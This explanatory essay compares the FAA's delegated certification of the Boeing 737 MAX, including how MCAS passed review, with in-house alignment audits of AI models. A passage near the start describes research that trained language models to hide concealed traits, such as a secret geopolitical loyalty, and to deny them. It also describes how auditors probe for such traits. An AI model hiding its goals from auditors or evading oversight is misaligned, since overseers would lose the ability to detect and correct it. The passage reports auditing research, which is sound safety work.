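# Certification by Manufacturers' Own Employees: the Boeing 737 MAX and In-House Auditors of AI Models

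## Aircraft certification, alignment audits and the question that joins them

Before a new airliner may carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, must approve its design and then each aircraft that leaves the factory. Under a power that Congress first granted in 1958, the FAA authorizes private people and organizations to do some of this work in its name. This practice is called delegation, and those authorized are called designees. Some designees are self-employed, and others work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they assess.

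Delegation of the second kind assumes that people whom a company pays can judge its product on the public's behalf, which is disputed. Several public bodies examined that assumption after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing's own employees had helped to certify. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because they employ people to find out whether their models have harmful tendencies, and customers and governments have to decide how far to trust those people's reports.

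Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after take-off, according to The Conversation. The first crash killed 189 people and the second killed 157, for a total of 346, according to DW's *Boeing 737 Max cleared to fly again by FAA* (2020). Investigators of both crashes pointed to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that was new to the 737 MAX and relied on a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA lifted its order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, which Levin (2020) described as the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history.

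People disagree about what the crashes imply about delegation. In April 2019 the US Secretary of Transportation appointed aviation and safety experts to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) judged the FAA's system effective but recommended changes. The committee described its approach as collaborative and did not set out to find fault, and it neither investigated the accidents nor evaluated the aircraft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, read the same events as a warning about "excessive self-certification and deference", in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. They argue for outside audits of AI companies, and several of them work for organizations that carry out such assessments.

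### Three certificates

A **type certificate** is the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into phases, each with duties for both the manufacturer and the agency. The manufacturer first briefs the FAA and applies. The two then settle the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet. Next, the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which explain how it will show by test, analysis, inspection or simulation that each part of the design meets the rules, and the FAA evaluates them. Prototype inspections, flight tests and a final board meeting follow.

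The Special Committee estimated that certification usually takes five to eight years. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX 8 in January 2012 and received its approval in March 2017. The approval was an amended type certificate, which covers changes to a design the FAA has already approved, in this case a line of aircraft going back to 1967. For these projects, the FAA concentrates on the changes and the areas they affect.

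A **production certificate** confirms that a manufacturer is able to build copies of the approved design. Before granting one, the FAA audits the factory's quality system, including its organization, facilities and control of materials and suppliers.

An **airworthiness certificate** covers one aircraft, identified by serial number, and attests that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company that holds a production certificate can obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". Boeing's own employees may issue them. The FAA withdrew that permission for the 737 MAX in 2019 and announced in July 2026 that it was restoring it in full (FAA, 2026).

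The three approvals catch different faults. A mistake on the assembly line may affect one aircraft or a batch, and a sound production system or a final inspection can catch it. A mistake in the design goes into every aircraft of the type, and checking that an aircraft matches its design will not reveal it. MCAS was part of the design, so the dispute over the two crashes mostly concerns the type certificate.

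### Showing and finding

Certification requires the applicant to *show* that a design complies with the rules and the FAA to *find* that it does. Suppose a rule sets the load that a passenger seat has to withstand. The manufacturer's engineers show compliance by loading a seat in a laboratory, recording what happens and writing a report. Somebody then makes the finding by reading the report, deciding whether the test was the right one and whether the seat passed, and accepting or rejecting the result.

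The manufacturer must always show that its design complies with the applicable requirements. It must also sign a statement that the design meets all of them, and it remains legally responsible for compliance throughout. The FAA is responsible for finding that the design complies, but it may do so through its own employees or through designees, and the Special Committee noted that FAA regulations do not require agency staff to take part in every finding. Delegation therefore changes only who makes the finding. On a delegated item, one Boeing engineer can write the test report and another, acting for the FAA, can accept it.

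Critics who speak of "self-certification" mean this overlap. The term is slightly imprecise, since only the second engineer holds a kind of public office. But the same company pays both engineers, and the argument depends on whether the second can set that aside.

### Alignment audits

In AI research, alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. An **alignment audit** investigates whether a model has harmful goals or tendencies, such as deceiving its users or doing more than it is authorized to do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors".

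In their own experiment, for example, they trained versions of an existing language model to have one concealed trait each, then trained these versions further so that they would seldom admit it. One trait was a secret geopolitical loyalty, which may surface only when a conversation touches on the right subject. An auditor who asks such a model whether it favours a certain country will usually learn nothing. The auditor has to use indirect methods, such as asking many varied questions, writing the first words of an answer and letting the model continue, or examining the computations inside the model.

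The investigator in the experiment was an AI agent that had to finish with ten guesses about the hidden trait. It identified the trait in 35.5% of its runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the most useful tool. The researchers could score these attempts because they had planted the traits. No one knows in advance what traits a commercial model hides, so when an auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something.

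This makes the auditor's task less defined than the certifier's. A person who makes a finding for the FAA compares a design with rules that the agency and the manufacturer settled beforehand. Alignment auditors have no such rules. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, called standards for outside assessment of AI nascent. An audit's result therefore depends more on what the auditor chooses to look for and when they stop.

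Most of this work still takes place inside the companies that build the models. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, by the journalist Kumari, reported in November 2026 that much of the safety testing remained in-house, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as firms with their own evaluation frameworks. Outsiders had tested models before, usually with the same access as an ordinary customer.

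In the autumn of 2026, a few outside evaluators gained closer access to AI developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in November with agreements with four organizations. One of them is Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, as Apollo describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

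### Four arrangements

Much of the disagreement about inside and outside assessors comes from treating several different relationships as one. The table separates four of them by who employs the assessor, who funds the work and who can hold the assessor accountable.

| Arrangement | Employer of the assessor | Source of the money | The assessor answers to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company that makes the product | That company | The company's management | An AI developer's in-house alignment auditors |
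| Delegated certification | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FAA for the certification work, the manufacturer for everything else | Boeing employees who make findings for the FAA |
| Audit by a private outsider | Another private organization | The company, a donor or a government, depending on the terms | The outside organization, within terms agreed with the company | METR's team at Anthropic |
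| Inspection by a public body | A government agency | Taxpayers, sometimes with fees from industry | The government | FAA engineers; the UK's AI Security Institute |

Self-assessment has the advantage that employees know the product and don't have to negotiate access to it. But the people who want the product released also direct the people who assess it. In-house alignment auditors and the Boeing engineers who prepare showings of compliance both work under this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

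**Delegated certification** adds a public authority to the same employment relationship. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the form most relevant to Boeing, the FAA delegates work to a company, which has a unit of its own employees do it. Unit members represent the head of the FAA when they make findings, and the agency can end a designation at any time and for any reason, but the manufacturer still decides their pay and prospects. The FAA calls Boeing's unit "an independent group within the company". That is the aim of the arrangement, but it is unclear from the description how often practice matches it.

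No US agency has given an AI developer's employees comparable authority, so the 737 MAX bears on in-house alignment auditors only by analogy. If pressure from their employer distorted Boeing employees' findings even under FAA supervision, auditors without such supervision are more exposed to the same pressure. If the certification of MCAS went wrong for some other reason, such as what the FAA's own staff did or did not know, the crashes are weaker evidence about who should employ an auditor.

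In an **audit by a private outsider**, the decisive fact is who employs the auditors, even if they work at the company they audit. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR's six evaluators have an office at Anthropic and use company equipment. They remain METR's staff, however, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can only require METR to remove material in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance.

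An outside auditor can still depend on the company. The company pays some auditors, and auditors need its permission to see confidential material. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after private auditors had examined their accounts, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

It also matters who picks the auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American. It observes that an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient if the company does the choosing and thorough if a public body does. The paper presents these as idealized types taken from the auditing literature, and it does not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked. Its scheme also has no separate category for delegated certification, in which the auditor is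 employed by the company, like an internal auditor, but has a public auditor's mandate.

**Inspection by a public body** takes the assessor off the company's payroll, but the assessor still needs the company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or move fast enough to do most of the auditing, and would leave the bulk of it to private firms under public oversight. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, and estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to do this.

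## How manufacturers' employees certify aircraft for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 left the FAA to decide how much certification work to delegate and to whom. Under the current wording, given in the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, the agency may delegate to "a qualified private person" matters related to issuing a certificate, including the examination, testing and inspection required before it is issued. The FAA's own regulations and internal orders, which it has changed several times, set most of the details, such as who selects designees and who supervises them.

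### From individual representatives to a company unit

The FAA's early designees were individuals. The agency appoints engineers as Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs), who may approve technical data on its behalf. According to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, Boeing employees served as DERs on parts of the 707's certification in the 1950s.

Delegation to whole companies came later, under several names. Boeing used two of the older forms in the early 2000s to certify the 777-300ER, a long-range airliner. In January 2004 the FAA proposed a single programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Its aims included expanding what organizations could approve and standardizing their functions to increase efficiency (FAA, *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*, 2004). The FAA issued the final rule in October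 2005. Boeing moved to ODA in 2009 and used it on the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X.

The FAA made the change mainly for efficiency. Its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2018), the order its staff followed in running the programme, states that managing organizations is more efficient than managing many individual designees. The FAA expected companies that received an ODA to reduce their number of DERs significantly, and required them to use the ODA wherever it covered the work. It did not promise an ODA to every qualified company. A company had to bring the FAA enough work to justify one, and the FAA had to benefit and have the staff to supervise the company.

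In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, Congress required the FAA to make progress toward "full utilization" of delegation. The Act shows that, shortly before the crashes, lawmakers thought the FAA delegated too little. It could not have affected the certification of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved the year before.

### Whom the certifier answers to

Boeing paid the DERs it employed, and the FAA supervised them. The agency assigns each DER an adviser, who observes the DER's work, reviews the paperwork and rates the DER satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. Boeing could propose an engineer for the role, but the FAA made the appointment.

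Under an ODA, the FAA deals with the company. The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), the federal rule, requires the company's unit to have at least one ODA administrator, a company employee who runs the unit. (The head of the FAA is also called the Administrator, but the two jobs are unrelated.) The FAA supervises the company through an Organization Management Team of FAA engineers and inspectors.

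Under the FAA's order, this team was not responsible for supervising or assessing individual unit members, except as a way of judging the organization. Unit members' "primary source of guidance" was their ODA administrator. The FAA's team leader was to contact the administrator first for information about a project, its schedule or a corrective action. Team members could talk to a unit member directly, but only about the delegated work that person was doing. If their advice might matter to others in the unit, they had to report it to their own team leader.

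The company also took over selecting the unit's members. The FAA checked its records for signs that a candidate had shown poor judgment or a lack of integrity, and it reviewed the company's selections for at least two years after granting an ODA. After that it expected to stop, unless the company had made too few appointments to judge or had documented problems. Boeing's ODA was already four years old when this version of the order took effect in 2013. Engineering unit members had to meet the same standards as DERs, except that experience inside a delegated organization could replace experience working directly with the FAA.

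The FAA recognized that unit members could face pressure from their employer, so it wrote protections into the rule and the order. The eCFR rule requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do their work and to prevent conflicting duties "or other interference" from affecting it. The order required each member to have a position with enough time and authority to work without pressure from other parts of the company. The ODA administrator had to report to a manager senior enough to protect the unit. Senior executives had to sign a memorandum committing the company to use the same care and judgment as the FAA would. If new executives refused to sign, the FAA had to end the authorization.

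These protections have a weakness, because they make the company responsible for preventing its own interference. A unit member whose manager pushed for a quick approval would normally turn to the ODA administrator, who was another company employee. The FAA could still watch unit members at work and order the company to remove one for misconduct or poor work. But no one at the FAA was assigned to know a particular engineer and follow that engineer's decisions from project to project, as a DER's adviser did.

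It is hard to tell from the rules alone how much this mattered in practice. The Special Committee favoured delegation, but in 2020 it recommended that the FAA clarify how and when its specialists and unit members should discuss technical concerns directly. This suggests that both groups were unsure. Part of the older arrangement has since returned. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* covers people whom aircraft designers select from January 2022 onward, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* reports that a revised order assigns FAA advisers to unit members at companies that hold type certificates.

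### One certification plan, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer with an ODA wants to strengthen an airliner's main landing gear so that it can carry heavier engines, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX. The certification plan for the landing gear sets out how the company will show compliance, and which tasks fall to the company and which to the FAA. The steps here follow the FAA's order as of June 2018. The agency had rewritten parts of it in September 2016, so most of the 737 MAX programme ran under earlier versions.

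The ODA administrator sends the FAA's team a programme notification letter containing the proposed certification plan, a plan for inspecting the parts that the company will test, the application form, and the company's recommendations about where the FAA should take part. The company is thus the first to propose how it should be supervised, and the FAA depends on what the company discloses in the letter. The Special Committee called the information that applicants provide at this stage crucial to the FAA's assessment of risk.

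**The FAA's decision.** The team leader consults the team's specialists and replies in writing. Unit members normally cannot begin delegated work on the project before they have the team's written agreement. The FAA may delegate everything in the plan or keep particular findings for its own engineers. Some items it has to keep by law or policy. For the rest, the order gives several reasons for keeping a finding:

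- the company has performed poorly in this area, or its earlier approvals led to problems in service;
- the company has not yet shown that it can judge compliance, for instance because the rule has changed or the design feature is new to it;
- the area is critical to safety, especially if judging it is subjective or calls for an independent review.

A company with a good record on similar parts could expect the FAA to delegate most of the work of certifying strengthened landing gear. The FAA should delegate less for a novel control system, but its team has to recognize from the documents it is given that the system is novel.

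The order favored delegation. The FAA's team had to give a reason for each item in which it took part, but not for items it delegated. The FAA used a scoring tool to estimate the risk attached to each regulation, but the order directed the team to delegate even high-risk regulations "when possible". The FAA could also change these decisions later. On the 737 MAX, it first kept 58 of 93 certification plans and delegated more of them as the project advanced.

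The company's engineers propose a test, such as loading the landing gear to its limit in a laboratory. If the FAA has delegated approval of test plans, a unit member decides whether the test can show that the design complies with FAA rules. The order advised the FAA's team to look carefully at a company's experience before delegating this step. That caution is justified because, if the plan leaves out an important condition, an accurate report of the results will not reveal the omission.

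An inspector then checks that the landing gear in the laboratory matches the drawings. The company signs a statement that it does, and a unit member confirms this on the FAA's behalf. The same person may not sign for the company and confirm for the FAA, although both people may work for the company.

A unit member, who may watch the test, checks that it followed the plan and reads the results. If the company used a computer model instead of a physical test, the unit member checks that the company has validated the model. If the results satisfy the rule, the unit member signs a statement of compliance on an FAA form. When the FAA has kept the compliance finding for itself, the unit member instead uses the form to recommend approval, and an FAA engineer decides, starting from work that a company employee has already endorsed.

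From October 2016 the FAA could let some companies omit the unit member's approval, so that their engineers' showing of compliance also served as the finding. The FAA had to consider the item low-risk, and the company had to have succeeded with the same method on earlier projects of similar complexity. The company also had to use the same people or a documented procedure that the FAA could audit.

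When every plan is complete, the company certifies that the whole design meets the rules, and the unit signs a statement of completion. The FAA then issues a type certificate or an amended type certificate, a step it cannot delegate to the manufacturer. It bases this decision largely on findings by unit members.

The FAA's team has to inspect each company with an ODA at least once every 24 months. It checks whether the unit's procedures are adequate, whether members have followed them and whether their technical decisions are acceptable. The team usually gives 30 days' notice, but it can come at any time without notice. The order put the expected length of an average inspection at a week, including travel, though the length depends on the company's activity and the safety impact of its approvals. An accident or complaints by the company's employees may prompt an extra inspection.

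Between inspections, members of the FAA's team visit the company at least once a year and review samples of its completed work, but they are not expected to assess every unit member. The only yearly review that covers everyone in the unit is the company's own mandatory audit, which must evaluate each member and check the member's work for accuracy. An FAA engineer might never look at the finding on our landing gear unless it fell into a sample or something went wrong in service.

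If a unit member approves an unsafe part, the FAA can order airlines to correct it, and the company normally has 30 days to explain the cause and propose a remedy. The FAA can also suspend or end a company's ODA, which is a credible threat to a small repair business. Doing so to Boeing would be much harder, because the FAA would have to do the unit's work itself or leave it undone.

### What the FAA cannot delegate

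The Special Committee lists several decisions that belong to the government alone. Three of them involve the rules themselves:

- An exemption excuses a company from a rule.
- A special condition is an extra rule for one design, which the FAA writes when a new or unusual feature falls outside the existing standards.
- A finding of equivalent safety accepts a design that does not meet the letter of a rule but provides the same level of safety in another way.

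Designees also cannot approve departures from FAA policy or new and unproven technologies, and the FAA's order bars them from interpreting airworthiness standards. Under these limits, unit members decide whether a design meets the standard, but only the government decides what the standard is.

The division is less clear in practice. Once the FAA has defined the terms of an equivalent level of safety, unit members may judge whether the design meets them. New technology is also harder to separate out than it appears in the committee's list. Under the order, a new design feature was a reason for the FAA to keep a finding only if the company lacked experience with it, and the FAA's team had to judge whether it did. A feature that looked like a small extension of a familiar system could therefore pass to the company's unit without anyone breaking a rule.

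The FAA also keeps some decisions about how people will use the aircraft, including its review of crew training and the demonstration that passengers can evacuate in an emergency. Pilots and inspectors from a separate part of the FAA handle much of this work. The Special Committee warned that they might be disconnected from the engineers who approve the design, and recommended involving the pilots and inspectors earlier.

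### The FAA's team for Boeing

Boeing is large enough to have a dedicated FAA office, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in the Seattle area, which supplies most of the team that supervises Boeing's ODA. The office's staff audit the ODA, review finished projects, witness tests, take part in flight tests, and stay involved in work that is safety-critical, novel or unusual. Other FAA offices contribute test pilots, specialists in airline operations and maintenance, engineers who monitor aircraft in service, and inspectors of Boeing's factories. According to the Special Committee, the team does a detailed audit every two years, and each member completes a yearly review in their own speciality.

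According to the committee's figures from January 2020, the FAA's aircraft certification service had about 1,340 staff, and there were about 7,500 designees in the private sector, or between five and six for each member of that staff. Boeing alone had 1,399 unit members, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing, which was slightly more than the entire staff of the certification service.

These counts of people overstate the difference in working time. A designee may spend only part of the week on FAA work, and the order allowed everyone in a unit except its lead administrator to work part-time. The 1,340 also had much more to do than certify new airliners. From 2013 to 2017 the service issued 4,173 approvals for modifications to existing designs, 10,340 approvals for replacement parts, and 1,809 orders to correct unsafe conditions. It also supervised designees throughout the country.

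Based on these figures, the FAA could not take back Boeing's delegated work with the staff it had. Ending delegation would therefore require the agency to hire engineers on a large scale or certify fewer aircraft. The committee did not estimate how many people the FAA would need to make every finding itself, and the number cannot be determined from these figures.

### The European alternative

The Special Committee observed that Canada and Europe also use "a form of delegation". The European version has a different legal structure, in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the design organization itself. To qualify, a manufacturer must have a system for assuring the quality of its designs. Before the company submits a showing of compliance, engineers who did not prepare it must check it. A separate group inside the company monitors whether the system works.

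EASA then decides, based on risk, which showings its own staff will examine. It accepts the company's declarations on the rest and issues the type certificate. An approved organization may also approve minor design changes itself. The engineers who check showings work for the company and do not act in EASA's name, so the European system has no exact counterpart to Boeing's unit members.

The European approach removes the ambiguity of having an employee represent the regulator, but the company still pays the person who checks the work. An American unit member has at least a formal duty to the FAA, which could be an advantage if the agency backs it up. The Special Committee also saw some merit in the European approach. It asked the FAA to consider minimum organizational requirements for companies that seek design approvals, in line with earlier advisory groups' proposal for "certified design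 organizations."

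## How the 737 MAX's flight-control software passed certification

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), and Boeing mounted them in a different position. These changes made the aircraft less stable in some flight conditions. Boeing developed MCAS to deal with this, according to the preliminary findings of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

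### What MCAS did

Pilots raise and lower an airliner's nose with two surfaces on its tail. The elevator follows the movements of the control column. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the larger, slower-moving horizontal stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabilizer moves too far, it can overpower the elevator.

Under FAA rules, the control column should become harder to pull as a pilot tightens a manoeuvre. The most detailed technical account of how the 737 MAX met such rules is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned it from specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and none of the FAA members had worked on the 737 MAX. The team found that without assistance the aircraft might have failed the handling rules at high speed. MCAS turned the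 stabilizer to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder. The reviewers considered this a new use of the stabilizer because it was meant to change how the column felt, not to trim the aircraft.

Boeing intended MCAS to act only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack was abnormally high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The reviewers noted that it lacked "voting", a common safeguard in which a computer compares sensor readings before acting. A single faulty sensor could therefore activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

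MCAS turned the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, about a third faster than the pilots' electric trim, which moves it at 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up. MCAS stopped and reset when the pilots used their trim switches against it, but it could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that MCAS activated repeatedly in both crashes and pushed the nose down. The FAA's own review (FAA, 2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as separate safety issues.

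### How its authority grew

Revision C of Boeing's requirements for the flight-control software, MCAS, covered high speeds only, as did an earlier MCAS on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. During Boeing's flight tests, which began in January 2016, the 737 MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

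The extension allowed MCAS to activate in conditions found on a normal flight, not only in an extreme manoeuvre. It also let the software move the stabilizer further, because air exerts less force on the tail at low speed and it takes a larger movement to have the same effect. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the FAA limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of movement at a time, but that the version in service could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees. The newspaper put the stabilizer's full nose-down travel at just under 5 degrees, so two uncorrected commands could use up all of it.

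The larger limit also made the pilots' reaction time matter more. At 0.27 degrees per second, a command of 0.6 degrees takes about 2.2 seconds, and the stabilizer ends up in the same position whether a pilot reacts quickly or slowly. A command of 2.5 degrees lasts more than nine seconds, so how far the stabilizer moves depends on when a pilot stops it.

### The four-second assumption

To show that a system is safe, a manufacturer first lists the ways each of the system's functions can fail and rates how serious each failure would be. The rating sets the highest acceptable probability of the failure, which is about one in ten million per flight hour for a "hazardous" failure and about one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. No single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a rating of catastrophic would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

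Boeing rated an erroneous MCAS activation as less serious than a runaway stabilizer, a failure in which the stabilizer keeps moving without a command and for which airline pilots already had to train. The analysts assessed whether a human was likely to be able to complete the procedure effectively, according to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. They concluded that pilots would.

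This conclusion depended on how quickly pilots would act. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a malfunction introduced on purpose, usually one second to recognize it and three to react. Manufacturers had come to use the same four seconds to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. In four seconds MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees (0.27 degrees per second), which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome.

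The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting those times. It traced the three-second reaction to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do, whereas an airline pilot expects a normal flight. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer delays, even for events the pilots expected. FAA studies of private pilots found that some took minutes. The rules also required little evidence, since a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

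The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. It also found that some of Boeing's unit members knew about this and did not tell the FAA.

The same assumption about pilots led Boeing to treat repeated activations as no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. Before MCAS existed, Boeing's engineers had analysed what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other gave false readings. They had rated that combination catastrophic, so they did not revise the analysis when they added MCAS. As a result, they never worked through the simpler case of one sensor giving false readings. A false reading also sets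 off other cockpit alerts, which could distract the crew just as the stabilizer began to move.

A further step in the calculation depended on MCAS being dangerous only in rare conditions. Boeing took a probability of one in a thousand that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant part of its operating range and multiplied it by the probability that the system would fail. To reach one in ten million, the system then needed a failure rate of only one in ten thousand:

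10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers objected that this was not a standard method, and that the FAA had meant the one-in-a-thousand figure to help choose flight tests. The discount is reasonable only if an erroneous command is much less dangerous in ordinary flight, which depended on pilots correcting it promptly. Both aircraft were in ordinary flight, shortly after take-off, and their crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

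### An amended certificate and a revised system

Because Boeing sought an amended type certificate, the FAA's Changed Product Rule limited the review to the changes and the areas they affected. Boeing listed 12 significant changes, including the engines, landing gear and wingtips. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions".

Under this rule, the angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed them from the 737 NG and adding MCAS did not affect how they worked. But a false reading mattered more on the 737 MAX than on the older aircraft, because it could now make MCAS lower the nose. The reviewers recommended that the FAA also examine unchanged parts that affect a change.

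Similarly, FAA rules require manufacturers to show that crews can safely use new cockpit equipment, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to this requirement, and nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with it. The FAA and Boeing did fly the aircraft with MCAS working and with MCAS switched off, according to the Special Committee, but neither condition reproduces a false activation.

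The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new type certificate would have made a difference, and the experts said it would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Many of them worked in the system they were assessing, so their answer is informed opinion rather than a test of the claim. A new certificate would at least have brought the unchanged sensors back into the review, though it is uncertain whether anyone would then have connected them with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule correctly, and that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effects.

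Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the 737 NG's speed trim system, which adjusted the stabilizer automatically. At an internal meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff were concerned that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training, according to minutes described in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. As a result, MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

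The description could have been innocent, since MCAS did share the speed trim system's computer and moved the same surface. Boeing's engineers told the reviewers that they did not consider MCAS new, partly because the 767 tanker already had one. The reviewers disagreed, and thought the differences from the tanker's version were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out to the FAA.

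### The safety assessment and the pilots' training

Boeing did not keep all its certification documents up to date as the software changed. Its system safety assessment, the document meant to show that the finished design is safe, stopped at Revision C. The reviewers found no documented analysis of risks or failures in any later version. Boeing had decided that extending MCAS to low speeds required no update because high speed was the critical case. Some certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment still described the earlier MCAS.

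The Special Committee reported that Boeing had considered an erroneous activation throughout the flight envelope, the full range of speeds and manoeuvres for which an aircraft is approved. This is difficult to reconcile with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's account. The review is the stronger source on this point because its members spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification documents, while the committee relied mainly on briefings and had instructions not to evaluate the assumptions behind the analysis.

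Even the up-to-date parts of the analysis reached the FAA late and in pieces. The agency received a summary of Boeing's hazard ratings when it was about to authorize its own flight tests, which the reviewers considered much too late to influence the design. The details, including the assumptions about pilots, remained in internal Boeing documents. Boeing wrote many of the certification documents by revising those for the 737 NG, so no single document described all of MCAS.

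The FAA's Flight Standardization Board sets pilot training requirements by comparing a new model with one that pilots already fly and grading the extra training on a scale. Boeing wanted level B, which requires only aided instruction, such as a computer course, and no simulator. The FAA had raised the possibility that the combined changes in the 737 MAX would require more training. Boeing replied that earlier projects offered no precedent for counting combined effects, and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on January 26, 2016.

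At about the same time, Boeing removed a description of MCAS from the draft manual for 737 MAX pilots. Boeing and the FAA had no formal process to ensure that specialists in every relevant field agreed to the removal. The board completed its decision in February 2017, allowing pilots qualified on the 737-800 to move to the 737 MAX without simulator sessions. The reviewers concluded that the board was not fully aware of MCAS. The board would not have known from the information it had that anything was missing.

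The training decision and the hazard rating depended on each other. The rating assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS failure as a kind of runaway stabilizer and respond correctly. The FAA then concluded that MCAS required no additional training or procedures. Pilots did not learn that the system existed or how its failure would differ from the runaway stabilizer they had practised.

### What the FAA did not know

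Boeing mentioned MCAS in briefings to the FAA, and FAA test pilots learned about its extension to low speeds in the summer of 2016. But AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reported that Boeing submitted no certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power to lower the nose. Key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the Inspector General's investigators that they did not know about the increase.

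The Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), first published a timeline without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020), then an audit in February 2021. In the audit, the OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

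The two reviews agree closely on what was missing:

- how MCAS worked, including its sensor inputs and the limits on its movement;
- the extension to low speeds, and when the software would now activate;
- the assumptions about pilots' reactions, which Boeing left out of the safety assessment it submitted;
- the danger of several erroneous activations on one flight.

The audit found that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to say which changes from an earlier model are significant. According to Gates, the auditors concluded that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant. The briefings that mentioned MCAS's extension to low speeds played down its importance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not assess the briefings because it had no access to their contents, but it concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned the key details from the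 documents Boeing submitted.

Groups within the FAA seldom shared what they knew. The test pilots knew of the extension, but the engineers judging the safety documents and the people deciding on training did not. This part of the failure is the FAA's own, since its test pilots and engineers did not have to communicate through Boeing employees.

Staffing probably made matters worse. When the reviewers examined the FAA office that supervised Boeing, it had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new engineers with little certification experience. The auditors counted 47 people in the office and said the demand to meet certification schedules had shaped its culture.

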